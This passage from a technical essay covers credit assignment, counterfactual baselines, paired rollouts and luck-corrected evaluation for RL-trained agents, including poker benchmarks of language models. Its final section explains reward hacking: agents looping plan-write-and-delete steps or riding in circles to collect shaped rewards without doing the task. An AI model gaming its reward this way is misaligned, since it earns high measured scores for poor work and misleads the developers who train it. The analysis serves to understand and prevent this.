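Each start's credit now equals its advantage in every run. This method still requires a value estimate for the state after the server. If the developer subtracts the new baseline from the final result instead of from that estimate, the variance of a sloppy start's credit falls only from 0.24 to 0.23, because most of the luck comes later.

The same idea works on the last step, where a TD error contains all the luck of the result. Suppose the unopened file that determines whether fix y will work has no effect on fix x, and the developer reads it after the run. If the file shows that y was certain to work, the baseline is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.90, so y gets +0.10 instead of +0.55. If it shows that y was certain to fail, the baseline is 0.30 and y gets −0.30. Since y works a quarter of the time, its average credit is 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × (−0.30) =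 −0.20, which is its true advantage.

### What a baseline may contain

These baselines are valid because the extra information gives no clue to which action the agent took. If Φ stands for that information, the condition is

P(a | s, Φ) = π(a | s)

The server is up 80% of the time whichever way the agent starts, so its state gives no information about how the agent worked. Facts settled before the action, such as the file's contents, meet the condition automatically.

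Suppose instead that sloppy work overloads the server, so that it is up only 40% of the time after a sloppy start. A sloppy start is worth 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.30, a careful one is still worth 0.60, and the sloppy start's advantage is −0.15. But if the developer keeps treating the server's status as luck, the average credit for a sloppy start is only −0.08. This leaves out almost half the blame because the agent isn't penalized for the outages it caused.

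In the extreme case, the baseline includes the final result. It then equals the return in every run, so every credit is zero and the agent learns nothing.

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a correction can rescue a baseline that violates the condition. The credit becomes

G − V(s,Φ) × π(a | s) / P(a | s,Φ)

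Suppose we use the value after the server in place of G in the overload example. With the correction, a sloppy start gets −0.425 when the server is up and +0.03 when it is down. The average is the correct −0.15, but the two credits are much further apart than they were without the correction, so the correction removes the bias but can add noise.

### Learning what counts as luck

Mesnard and colleagues' main method, Counterfactual Credit Assignment (CCA), tries to satisfy the condition instead of correcting for its violation. They illustrate the aim with Alice, who plays badly in a soccer match that her team wins thanks to a strong teammate. Alice could not have known beforehand how good her teammate was. Once she knows, she can see that a win was to be expected, so the result gives her little reason to play the same way again.

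CCA has to find such facts by itself. One network reads the whole run and produces a summary, Φ. Two other networks shape it:

- A value network predicts the return from the state and Φ. Its errors push Φ to include whatever explains the result.
- A classifier tries to guess the action from the state and Φ. If its guesses are better than the policy's own probabilities, a penalty pushes the telltale information out of Φ.

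The credit is G − V(s,Φ). If the condition holds exactly, the average update is correct, and the average squared credit is never larger than with V(s) as the baseline.

In one test, an agent in a small grid world can pick up a key, collects ten apples, and then earns a reward of 1 at a door if it has the key. The apples are worth either 1 each or 10 each in a given run. For an agent that always collects every apple but normally ignores the key, the ordinary baseline is 55. A run in which it takes the key and opens the door therefore scores 46 above the baseline when apples are worth 10 and 44 below it when they are worth 1. If the baseline accounts for the apples' value, the run scores 1 above it in both cases. Standard training needed about 3 billion steps to open the door 80% of the time, and CCA learned the task much faster.

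CCA did worse than ordinary training in a simpler task with almost no random noise. Φ still contained some information about the action, so CCA attributed part of the reward to chance when the agent had earned all of it. Weakening the penalty made performance much worse. A developer may not notice such a leak, because it improves the value network's predictions.

Leaks would probably be harder to prevent in a language-model agent. Most of what follows a turn, including the agent's own later messages, contains information about that turn, so a penalty strong enough to remove that information might also remove the useful evidence of luck. Mesnard and colleagues ran tests only on small artificial tasks.

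### Working backwards from the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare the probability of an action before and after the outcome is known. They call the second one the hindsight probability, h. If an action had no bearing on the outcome, the ratio h/π is 1. One version of the method uses the return as the outcome:

credit = (1 − π(a | s) / h(a | s,G)) × G

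This is the corrected baseline from above, with the final result as Φ. Careful starts make up 60% of the coding agent's successful runs, so a careful start gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.6 = +0.17 when the run succeeds. A sloppy start gets 1 − 0.5/0.4 = −0.25 in a success, so it is penalized even when the run gets lucky. Both get zero credit when the run fails. The average credit is +0.10 for a careful start and −0.10 for a sloppy one, which is correct, and the variance for a sloppy start is only 0.015.

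A drawback of this method is that h must be estimated. With a 0/1 reward, h/π in a success equals Q(s,a)/V(s), as in the formula for imitating successes, so anyone who knew h exactly would already know whether the action was better than average. Small errors in the estimate also matter. If the estimated share of sloppy starts among successes were 45% instead of 40%, the average credit for a sloppy start would shrink from −0.10 to −0.04. In the key-and-apples task, both versions of the method struggled even when every apple had the same value, and Mesnard and colleagues suspect that imperfect estimates of h were the cause.

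*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the agent's own language model to estimate h. Its method, HCAPO, puts the successful final state into the prompt and recomputes the probability of each action. It then divides each new probability by the average of the new probabilities over the run, rather than by the action's original probability.

That substitution changes what the ratio measures. Suppose a routine click has a probability of 0.90 with or without the outcome in the prompt, and the average for the run is 0.60. The true ratio is 1, but HCAPO's is 1.5. If including the outcome raises a crucial action's probability from 0.10 to 0.30, the true ratio is 3, but HCAPO's is 0.5. HCAPO therefore partly rewards actions for being predictable. It also cancels any negative hindsight credit in successful runs, so a poor step in a lucky success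 still receives the positive credit for the whole run.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO nevertheless succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for GRPO, and on 73.8% of WebShop tasks, compared with 66.1%. GiGPO improved on GRPO by about as much. Spreading the credit over neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld score to 96.9%.

*GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating h. In a deterministic environment, an action taken in state s always leads to the same next state s′, so the hindsight ratio for a success is V(s′)/V(s). GraphHCA uses the logarithm of this ratio, log V(s′) − log V(s), as the raw credit. It estimates the values by merging identical states from a group of runs into a graph and passing the final results backwards through it. It then compares actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does. On ALFWorld, it beat GRPO by up to 24.6 points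 and the best competing step-level method by up to 4.7.

The result is close to a TD error on a logarithmic scale and would have the same problem in a random environment. A careful start when the server is down would get log(0.40/0.50) = −0.22, and a sloppy start when it is up would get −0.11.

### Several agents at once

When agents work as a team, each agent's luck includes what the others did. *Difference rewards* address this by giving an agent the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the best-known counterfactual baseline, COMA, to this idea.

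COMA comes from *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017). A central critic estimates Q for the actions of the whole team. The credit for agent i is

Q(s, all actions) − Σ πᵢ(a′) Q(s, a′, the others' actions)

where the sum runs over every action a′ that agent i might have taken. Suppose two agents act at the same time, and the second one's choice is a good one. The team's chance of success is 0.90 if the first agent works carefully and 0.70 if it works sloppily. If it chooses each equally often, its baseline is 0.80, and sloppy work gets −0.10 even though the team will probably succeed.

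The baseline is valid because the others choose without seeing the first agent's current action. If the second agent responded to the first agent's work, its response would be partly caused by the first agent, as with the overloaded server. The sum is also impractical when an action is a whole turn of text. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages over the teammates' behaviour instead of holding it fixed, so it measures an agent's typical effect rather than its effect in one run.

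### Replaying a run with different actions

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, use a simulator to answer the counterfactual question directly:

1. Record a run.
2. Pick some of its actions at random and replace them with fresh choices from the policy.
3. Replay the run, reusing the recorded result wherever the state and action are the same as before and drawing a new one elsewhere.
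4. Subtract the new return from the recorded one and divide the difference among the actions.

The division follows the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. Each action's credit is the average difference in return between keeping it and replacing it with a fresh choice, taken over all combinations of other replacements. The credits add up to the recorded return minus the return of a run in which every action is a fresh choice.

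Li and colleagues test this on a task that separates skill from luck. The first action selects one of two branches. The last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0 on the skill branch, while a coin toss decides it on the luck branch, regardless of the last action. They argue that the last action should get no credit on the luck branch, and that the first action should get more credit for leading to the skill branch. Of the methods they compare, only theirs meets both requirements.

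The ordinary advantage meets the first requirement but not the second. This is a disagreement about definitions more than an error. An agent that acts at random succeeds half the time on either branch, so the choice of branch doesn't affect its success rate. The skill branch is better only for an agent that will learn to choose the right last action.

In a 100-step version of the task with no added noise, several older methods learned at least as reliably as the Shapley method. When every reward included random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the Shapley method did best. In another noisy task, where only the first of 100 actions mattered, it found the best policy in all its training runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. All these tasks have few states, and the method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

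The third step of the replay also limits which luck the method can hold constant. In the coding example, replacing a careful start with a sloppy one creates a new combination of state and action. The replay would then draw the server's state again, so the credit for that step would still include luck from the server's state.

Ordinary data cannot show whether the server would have been up after the other action, because the statistics are the same whether one random draw sets the server's state for both actions or each action has its own draw. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) note in *Look Back* that several causal models can fit the same environment, and that any of them gives the right update on average. But the choice of model affects how noisy the update is. The baselines of 0.55 and 0.30 remove the server's luck because they assume a single shared draw.

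Kim and colleagues train a model to edit a recorded run to show what another action would have led to under the same conditions. They use the edited runs' returns as the baseline. Editing can be easier than predicting a new run from scratch when the environment is complicated and the action changes little of it. They prove this for certain cases and find that editing leads to better policies in such environments. The method can fully reproduce only *visible* noise, which the recorded step reveals. If the run never showed whether the server was up, the model would have to estimate whether it was.

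### Giving a whole group the same luck

GRPO already compares several runs of the same task, so a developer with a simulator can give all of them the same tool faults. Sakib (2026) studies this method in *Luck Is Not Skill* and calls it *paired rollouts*. The agent still samples its actions independently in each run, and the next group gets a new schedule of faults.

In the coding example, an ordinary group mixes runs with the server up and runs with it down, and its mean is near 0.50. In a paired group, the server is either up in every run or down in every run, so the mean is near 0.55 or 0.30, respectively. The paired group's mean serves as the counterfactual baseline, so there is no need to train a critic or a model of luck.

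Sakib's schedule attaches a random draw to each event, identified by the tool, the record and how often the agent has already made that request. The second attempt to read a certain order then gets the same draw in every run, whatever the agent did in between and however it words the request. Making the fifth tool call fail in every run would not help, because the runs soon diverge.

The possible benefit depends on the *luck share*:

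luck share = variance of the average reward between schedules / total variance of the reward

If the schedule covers only the package server, the luck share in the coding example is 0.01/0.25, or 4%. The other 96% combines skill with the luck of the agent's own sampling and any interaction between faults and choices, such as a fault that only some runs recover from.

To measure the luck share, Sakib takes a fixed policy and a task, draws eight schedules and runs the agent eight times under each, which gives an 8-by-8 table of rewards. The spread within rows estimates the variance that the schedule does not explain. The row averages would differ a little by chance anyway, so the calculation subtracts that part:

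schedule variance = (mean square between rows − mean square within rows) / 8

Negative results count as zero, which makes the estimate about 0.03 too high when the schedule has no effect. The study averages the luck share over 16 tasks, for a total of 1,024 runs.

Pairing reduces the variance of the difference between two runs' rewards by a fraction equal to the luck share, because the effect of the schedule cancels. With a luck share of 0.35, a developer would need about 1.5 times as many unpaired comparisons as paired ones to get the same precision.

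### How pairing can make updates noisier

A training update multiplies each run's credit by the gradient of its actions, and that product can become noisier even when the differences between rewards become less noisy. Sakib's counterexample has one decision with two equally likely actions. One always succeeds and the other always fails, but the grader marks 10% of successes as failures. In groups of eight, sharing the grader's error across the group lowers the variance of reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450 but more than doubles the variance of the gradient, from 0.0026 to 0.0058.

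With independent errors, a typical group loses at most one success and still produces a useful update. A shared error instead turns every success in 10% of groups into a failure, so those groups produce no update and the other 90% produce the full one. The average update is the same in both cases, but updates vary more between groups when the error is shared.

This happens because all the successful runs in the example contain the same action and push the policy in the same direction. When successful runs push in different directions, as long texts usually do, independent errors add noise in all those directions, and sharing the error removes that noise. Sakib proves that, for this kind of grader error, pairing reduces the noise if and only if the average squared size of the error-free group update is smaller than a measure of how much the successful runs' gradients differ. The first quantity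 is 3.6 times the second in the counterexample, but it was 19–28% of the second in the language model Sakib trained.

Independent errors also create false contrasts when all eight runs are correct. If the grader wrongly fails one run, GRPO gives it a credit of −2.47 and the others +0.35, although there is nothing to learn. With a 10% error rate, these false contrasts appeared in 56% of the groups in which every run was correct, and pairing removed all of them.

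### A training experiment with paired runs

Sakib trained Qwen3.5-2B to handle customer requests in a simulated back office with 13 tools. A reliable grader compared the final database with the expected one. In the main condition, each tool call had a 25% chance of a fault, such as a temporary error, an outage or out-of-date data. Paired and unpaired agents had the same tasks, the same fault rate and the same 19,200 training runs, with three random seeds for each design.

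Sakib registered the criterion for success in advance. Pairing had to raise the average success rate over the course of training by at least 0.03, and it had to help with every seed. These are the results under tool faults:

| Seed | Average during training, paired | Unpaired | Final success, paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.641 | 0.587 | 65.4% | 61.4% |
| 1 | 0.621 | 0.623 | 64.1% | 63.1% |
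| 2 | 0.626 | 0.567 | 71.0% | 60.8% |

The average gain during training was 0.037 (95% interval −0.004 to +0.078), but the second seed showed a tiny loss, so the result missed the criterion. Final success was higher with pairing for all three seeds, by 5.1 points on average, but about two-thirds of the total gain came from the third seed. The other two gained 4.0 and 1.0 points.

A second condition had no tool faults, but the grader marked 10% of correct runs as failures. Pairing raised the average during training by only 0.003 and again missed the criterion. Training one of these paired agents a second time on different hardware changed its average by 0.05, more than the mean effect of pairing in either condition.

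This is close to the missing comparison described earlier, because the two designs differ only in how luck is distributed. It suggests that removing the luck of tool faults helps somewhat, but three seeds are too few to be sure. Sakib measured success, not how often the agents took poor steps. The simulator also had an unusually large amount of luck. An early version had a luck share of 0.03, no more than the estimate's own bias. After Sakib fixed several design flaws and added outages, the share was 0.33–0.38 before training and 0.44–0.53 after.

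Pairing did make the updates less noisy, reducing gradient variance at eight points in training by 40–63% under tool faults and 21–30% under grader errors. But six of those points came from the seed with no gain during training, so less noise did not reliably mean faster learning.

This may be because pairing leaves more groups with no differences in reward to compare. Under tool faults, 52–54% of paired groups had the same reward in every run, compared with about 13% of unpaired groups. A harsh fault schedule can make all eight runs fail, and an easy one can let them all succeed. Some of the differences that pairing removed were only luck, but others may have been useful.

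### Luck that the developer cannot hold constant

Pairing works well even when the agent influences its luck, because it fixes the random draws but not their consequences. An agent that makes needless calls will meet more faults than one that doesn't, and its lower reward counts against it. With a hindsight baseline that used the number of faults, the agent would wrongly escape some of the blame for its extra calls, because the number of faults partly reflects how many calls it made. With a 25% fault rate, eight calls produce two faults on average and four calls produce one.

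Leaving unobserved luck out of a hindsight baseline does less harm than including a fact that the action may have affected. If the logs do not record the server's state, the baseline goes back to 0.50, and the server's luck stays in the credit as noise that averages out. A developer who is unsure whether the action affected a fact does better to leave it out of the baseline.

Pairing requires control over the random draws, which live websites and other external services do not allow. Running a whole group at the same time might help in part, since a long outage would then hit every run. Pairing also cannot help when the environment has no randomness to share. For example, the luck of the search agents that Surio and colleagues studied comes entirely from the agents' own sampling, and removing it requires a value estimate or more runs.

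## Correcting an agent's score for luck in evaluation

The luck that makes training noisy also makes it hard to tell which of two agents is better. Suppose one coding agent succeeds 50% of the time, and another, which always starts carefully, succeeds 60% of the time. After 20 runs each, the worse agent has the higher score about one time in five. The expected gap reaches two standard errors only after about 200 runs each, and long runs are expensive.

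Poker researchers have had this problem for years. A program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than nine big blinds (forced bets that set the scale of the stakes) per 100 hands, which professionals consider a huge margin. Yet Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2017) describe the result in *AIVAT* as only on the edge of statistical significance. To correct for luck, they estimate how much of each result was due to it and subtract that amount.

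### Subtracting known luck

The correction needs chance events whose probabilities the evaluator knows. For each one, the evaluator calculates the luck term B with estimated values and subtracts it from the return:

corrected score = G − Σ [V̂(what happened) − average of V̂ over what could have happened]

In the coding agent's first run, the server was up after a sloppy start. That state is worth 0.45 and the average is 0.40, so the agent had 0.05 of good luck, and its success scores 0.95 instead of 1. In the second run the server was down, which was worth −0.20 in luck, so the failure scores 0.20 instead of 0. Corrected scores can fall outside the usual range of 0 to 1. For example, a success with the server down scores 1.20.

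Statisticians call the subtracted quantity a *control variate*. It averages zero for any fixed value function, even an inaccurate one. For example, the critic in the training example valued a sloppy start with the server up at 0.70 instead of 0.45. The critic's average value over the two server states is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.60, so the correction is +0.10 in 80% of runs and −0.40 in the other 20%, which averages to zero. The same error gave sloppy starts positive credit in training, but in evaluation it cancels over many runs because the wrong value enters both the term for what happened and the average.

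A poor estimate instead makes the corrected score less precise. With exact values, the correction lowers the variance of a sloppy start's score from 0.24 to 0.23. With the overrated state, the variance stays at 0.24, and a still higher value would make the corrected score noisier than the raw one. The correction depends only on the estimated gap between the two server states, so a critic that overrates both by the same amount doesn't change it.

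Even the exact correction saves only about 4% of the runs in this example, because the server contributes little of the variance. By the general rule in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026), an optimally scaled control variate leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the variance, where ρ is the variate's correlation with the result. For the server after a sloppy start, ρ is about 0.2. Cutting the standard deviation to a third would require a ρ of about 0.94.

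### From the cards to the players' choices

*Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* (White and Bowling, 2009) traces the method to the *advantage-sum estimators* that Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2006. These estimators split a result into skill and luck, as in the skill-and-luck identity, then remove the luck. An early version, DIVAT, used a value function that experts designed by hand for one form of two-player poker.

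White and Bowling's own method, MIVAT, learns the value function from past hands. It estimates values only for positions that follow a chance event and defines the value before the event as the average of those estimates, which guarantees a mean correction of zero. It uses the linear value function that minimises the variance of the corrected results in the training hands. After training on 450,000 hands, MIVAT lowered the standard deviation on separate test hands from 5.67 to 2.39, close to DIVAT's 2.24.

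MIVAT corrects for the cards but not for the players' random choices, and good poker players randomise a lot. AIVAT, by Burch and colleagues, adds corrections for the choices of any player whose strategy the evaluator knows. It compares the value of the chosen action with the average value of all possible actions, weighted by how likely the player was to choose each one.

AIVAT also uses the fact that opponents cannot see a player's cards, so they would have acted the same way if the player had held different ones. It therefore replaces the single final result with an average over the hands the player could have held, weighted by how likely the player was to reach that point with each hand.

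Burch and colleagues tested the methods on a million hands of no-limit Texas hold'em in which a program played against itself:

| Method | Standard deviation per hand (chips) | Hands needed, relative to raw results |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 25.96 | 100% |
| MIVAT | 21.29 | 67% |
| MIVAT with averaging over possible hands | 16.07 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.10 | 10% |

Cutting the standard deviation by a factor of three gives the same precision with about a tenth of the data. The correction works best when the values suit the players. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, values learned from self-play reduced the standard deviation by 99.8% when the same strategy played itself. Against an opponent that called or raised at random, the reduction was 75%. Adding corrections for that opponent's choices lowered the reduction to 69%, so extra corrections can add noise when the values are wrong.

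### Why one corrected score says little about one run

AIVAT treats the tested agent's own choices as luck, although a training method would credit them as skill. The evaluator wants to know how good the policy is, so the particular action the policy happened to sample in one run is noise.

In the coding agent's first run, correcting for the two poor choices (−0.30 in total) as well as for the server raises the score from 0.95 to 1.25. In the second run, correcting for the two good choices lowers the score from 0.20 to −0.20. The first run now scores much higher even though the agent played it worse, because the correction removed the effect of its poor choices but not the +0.75 of luck in its final result. If the evaluator could also correct for the luck in the final results, both runs would score 0.50, the agent's true success rate. A perfect correction therefore gives every run the same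 score, regardless of how well the agent played it.

The poker program Pluribus shows why the average is still useful. Over 10,000 hands against human professionals, it lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands before correction, with a standard error of 8.8. Kim and Sandholm report that AIVAT changed this to a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. The raw loss was less than one standard error from zero, so the two results are compatible, but only the corrected one is good evidence that Pluribus was winning.

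### How much of poker is chance?

Cloud and Laber measured how much of the variation in poker results comes from the cards (*Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, 2020). They used hands that people had played against DeepStack, a program that beat professionals, and trained a neural network to predict a player's average profit from the cards alone. For most players, the cards explained between 0% and 2% of the variance.

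This seems to conflict with the table above, where MIVAT's correction for the cards removed a third of the variance. But the two results involve different players and measure different things. Cloud and Laber averaged over everything the players might have done with the same cards, while MIVAT values each card given the bets so far. The bets matter because a lucky last card affects the result much more when the pot is large.

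Cloud and Laber argue that their figure does not measure luck. If a player picks rock, paper or scissors at random against a machine that also picks at random, the player's average result is zero whatever the machine picks. By their measure, chance therefore explains 0% of the variance, even though the machine's pick helps decide every game. For the same reason, a fault schedule with a low luck share can still add noise worth correcting.

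### Testing language models at poker

Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, use AIVAT to test language models against a very strong poker program. The organisers know the card probabilities and their own program's strategy, so they don't need to know how likely the language model was to choose each action. Each model played 5,000 hands. These are some of the corrected results from March 2026, in big blinds per 100 hands:

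| Player | Corrected result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −16.0 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | −17.8 ± 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Always folds | −64.6 ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 | −136.2 ± 25.6 |

The correction makes such tests affordable. GPT-5.4's hands cost $1,915 and took 636 hours of running time, so ten times as many would have cost about $19,000. Even with the correction, the top three models' scores are too close to rank them with confidence. The scores measure losses to a single opponent that does not adapt, so they don't reflect predictable habits that another opponent could exploit.

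Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, used the same benchmark to test language models that received expert poker advice at each decision. Their appendix prints this formula for AIVAT:

v − Σₜ (E[v | sₜ, aₜ] − E[v | sₜ])

The printed formula has the right sign but does not match the original. It takes both expected values under a near-perfect *reference policy* and sums the differences over decision points. The original sums them over chance events and the choices of players with known strategies, using those players' actual action probabilities. The printed formula also leaves out the averaging over possible hands.

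The difference matters if the sum includes the tested agent's own decisions. Suppose the reference policy always starts carefully, and the tested agent always starts sloppily but otherwise acts the same way. The formula would subtract 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20 from every run's score, which would raise the tested agent's average from 0.40 to 0.60 and completely hide its mistake. This is probably only an error in the description, because the benchmark computes the scores itself.

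Li and colleagues put the reduction in variance at about thirtyfold, but the threefold cut in standard deviation that Provost and colleagues report implies only about ninefold. They also describe their error margins as one standard error in one place and as 95% intervals in another. With expert advice, Claude Opus 4.7 improved from −17.0 ± 2.8 to −8.7 ± 6.4. That gain is 1.2 standard errors if the margins are one standard error, and 2.3 if they are 95% intervals.

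### Fitting the values to the runs they correct

The correction is guaranteed to average zero only if the evaluator fixes the value function before seeing the results. Suppose an agent makes ten sloppy starts and finds the server up nine times, once more than expected. The average correction is then 0.1 times the estimated gap in value between server up and server down. After seeing the runs, an evaluator could lower the agent's average score by 0.10 by choosing a value of 1 for server up and 0 for server down, or raise it by 0.10 by reversing those values. Either change is as large as the true difference between the two agents at the start of this section.

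Kim and Sandholm show that a flexible value function can produce false results when it is fitted to the same hands it corrects. They gave the function a separate adjustable number for every situation in the Pluribus data. When they fitted these numbers to minimise the variance of the corrected scores, all 14 players appeared to win by more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. When they optimised for statistical significance instead, they could get significant results showing that every player had won, and also that every player had lost.

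Kim and Sandholm know of no published use of AIVAT that made this mistake, and they do not dispute the Pluribus result. They advise finalizing the value function before the evaluation. If data is scarce, an evaluator can divide the runs into ten parts and correct each part with values learned from the other nine, as they do in a second experiment.

That experiment also shows that correcting for luck with an honest value function can make the estimate noisier. When the value function was trained on few hands, the correction raised the standard error for Pluribus from 8.8 to 9.9. Giving less weight to hands where the value function's estimates were uncertain lowered it to 7.5. Kim and Sandholm report that this weighting needs 43% fewer hands, but that is relative to their own unweighted correction. Relative to the raw results, it needs about 27% fewer. Weighting can also introduce bias. If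 the estimates were less certain for an agent's long, failing runs, those runs would count for less and the agent would look better than it is.

### What carries over to tool-using agents

White and Bowling's method also covers single-agent tasks, but it assumes that the evaluator knows the probability of every chance event, which is true for a deck of cards but not for a live website. If an evaluator believes the package server is up 90% of the time when the true figure is 80%, the corrected scores are too high by 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 on average. This error cancels when comparing two agents that the server affects equally, but it favours an agent that copes badly with outages over one that copes well.

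One solution is to simulate the faults, so the evaluator sets their probabilities. The correction then stays fair even if the agent influences its luck, as long as the evaluator uses the probabilities that applied after the agent's action. If the agent's sloppy work overloads the server and leaves it up only 40% of the time, the average to subtract is 0.30 instead of 0.40, so the outages the agent caused still lower its corrected score.

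Another way to correct for luck is to give both agents the same random events, as shared fault schedules do in training. Poker has long had a version of this, which *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) calls duplicate hands. A program plays the same deal from both sides, against two people in separate rooms. Schmid considers the improvement modest because sharing the cards doesn't remove the luck in the players' choices.

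An evaluator can also run an older agent many times under each fault schedule and use its average scores as the value function. If the older agent succeeds 55% of the time with the server up and 50% overall, a new agent's success with the server up scores 1 − (0.55 − 0.50) = 0.95. The older agent needs many runs because subtracting the result of a single run would add more noise than it removes, but the evaluator can reuse those runs for every new agent.

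Correcting for the agent's own sampling is harder, because the agent has too many possible turns to list. The evaluator could instead sample several alternative turns from the same state and subtract their average estimated value from the actual turn's estimated value. The expected correction is still zero, because the actual turn and the alternatives come from the same distribution. This method requires a critic that can score a turn before the agent carries it out, but the evaluator does not have to finish the alternative runs.

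When none of this is possible, the evaluator can still repeat the runs and average the results. A process score, such as the one used to identify Lucky Passes among software repairs, cannot replace the success rate because it does not estimate how often the agent succeeds.

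## How errors in value estimates become reward hacking

In evaluation, errors in the value function make scores less precise, but the agent cannot exploit them because its policy is fixed. Training changes the policy according to the credit its actions receive, so a behaviour that gets too much credit because of an error becomes more common. The agent may then earn a high measured reward for poor work.

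The harm from an error in the estimate depends on how the developer uses it. The developer can use the estimate as a baseline, as the basis of a reward for progress, as a substitute for the rest of the run, or as the reward itself. The overestimate in the coding example, 0.70 for a state with a true value of 0.45, has a different effect in each case.

### A wrong baseline

When the wrong estimate is used as a baseline, it shifts the credit of both fixes equally, so the average update is still correct. The updates get noisier, because the average squared credit in that state rises from 0.25 to 0.31. This can matter, as in the two-action experiment, where a badly chosen baseline locked some agents into the worse action. But no behaviour earns extra credit on average, so the agent has nothing to exploit.

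### Rewarding changes in a potential

Developers often add rewards for progress so that the agent doesn't have to wait for the final result. This is called *reward shaping*, and it can change which behaviour is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that does not. The developer chooses a function Φ(s), the *potential*, which may be an estimate of the state's value, and adds this reward to each step:

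F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor. Any policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

With a discount factor of 1, the added rewards from any state s onwards telescope to the potential at the end of the run minus Φ(s). If the end potential is zero, the expected return of every action in s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s). The potential therefore acts as a baseline, and the best action stays the best however wrong the potential is. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the same identity holds for every policy, so a nearly optimal policy also stays nearly optimal.

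A loop shows how this differs from other added rewards. Suppose the coding agent can write a plan to a file and then delete it. The plan doesn't change the agent's 0.45 chance of success, but a scorer rates the state at 0.70 with the plan and 0.45 without it.

| Added reward | Writing the plan | Deleting it | One loop | Ten loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the score | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
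| Rises in the score only | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | +2.50 |
| The score itself | +0.70 | +0.45 | +1.15 | +11.50 |

Fixing the bug earns the agent a reward of 1. If the agent's reward is the score itself, writing and deleting a plan once earns more than 1, so the agent does best to repeat that loop until its turns run out. If it receives only the increases in the score, five loops are enough to earn at least as much as fixing the bug.

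The second rule caused a well-known failure in 1998, which Klassen recounts. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles 20–50 metres in radius. In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1 and a move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, so one move forward and one back give a total reward of 1. Subtracting 3 for the move back brings the total to −2, the same as without the bonus.

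The guarantee has several conditions:

- The added reward must use the same discount factor as the return, as *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) notes. If the agent discounts later rewards by 0.95 per step but earns the plain difference in potential, the first plan-and-delete loop gains 0.25 − 0.95 × 0.25 = 0.0125.
- The potential must be zero at the end of every run, including runs that hit a turn limit. Otherwise, an agent that starts at 0.50 and stops in a state rated 0.70 earns +0.20 even if it fails.
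- If there is no discounting, every run must eventually end.

The potential can depend on the whole history of the run, but not every bonus for progress fits the potential-based formula. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate but can still change which runs the agent prefers. Repeated bonuses are worse because they can favour longer runs. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that potential-based rewards lower every policy's expected reward by the same constant, while rewards for particular patterns of actions can change which policy is best.

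### Keeping the end potential on purpose

Developers sometimes want to reward partial progress in failed runs. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) does this for long computer tasks on which an untrained agent succeeds so rarely that many groups give GRPO no training signal.

Each of their tasks comes with a hidden, correct solution, which a program uses to score the agent's files from 0 to 1 after every turn. The rewards for changes in this score add up to the final score, and the total reward is

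(1 if the agent submits a correct solution, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × final score

A successful run earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25. The agent still gains nothing by looping, but the guarantee no longer holds because the end potential isn't zero. Suppose a risky approach succeeds 10% of the time and otherwise leaves nothing usable, while a safe approach always completes 80% of the work but never succeeds. The risky approach earns 0.125 on average and the safe one 0.20, so training favours the safe approach.

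This makes errors in the score more dangerous than errors in an ordinary potential. Hu and colleagues therefore accept a task only if 14 attempts to game the score all earn zero and the score rises steadily along a correct solution. The program that measures progress also shares no code with the one that checks the final result, so a bug in one is less likely to affect the other.

Errors in an ordinary potential are easier to correct. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding potential-based rewards leads to the same updates as initializing the action-value estimates with the potential. A wrong potential is therefore a bad first guess, which the agent can correct with experience.

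### Letting the estimate replace the rest of the run

A potential is harmless only if each step's credit includes all later changes in that potential. GAE with λ = 0 leaves them out, so sloppy starts in the coding example earned +0.10 on average instead of −0.10.

A critic that keeps learning from real outcomes can correct this, and it gets more evidence about the state as the agent visits it more often. Suppose each round of training removes a fifth of the critic's error and nothing else changes. The average credit for a sloppy start is then +0.10, +0.06, +0.03, 0.00 and −0.02 over five rounds. The agent becomes sloppier for a few rounds and then recovers, unless careful starts have become too rare by then. With a fixed scorer, the credit is +0.10 in every round.

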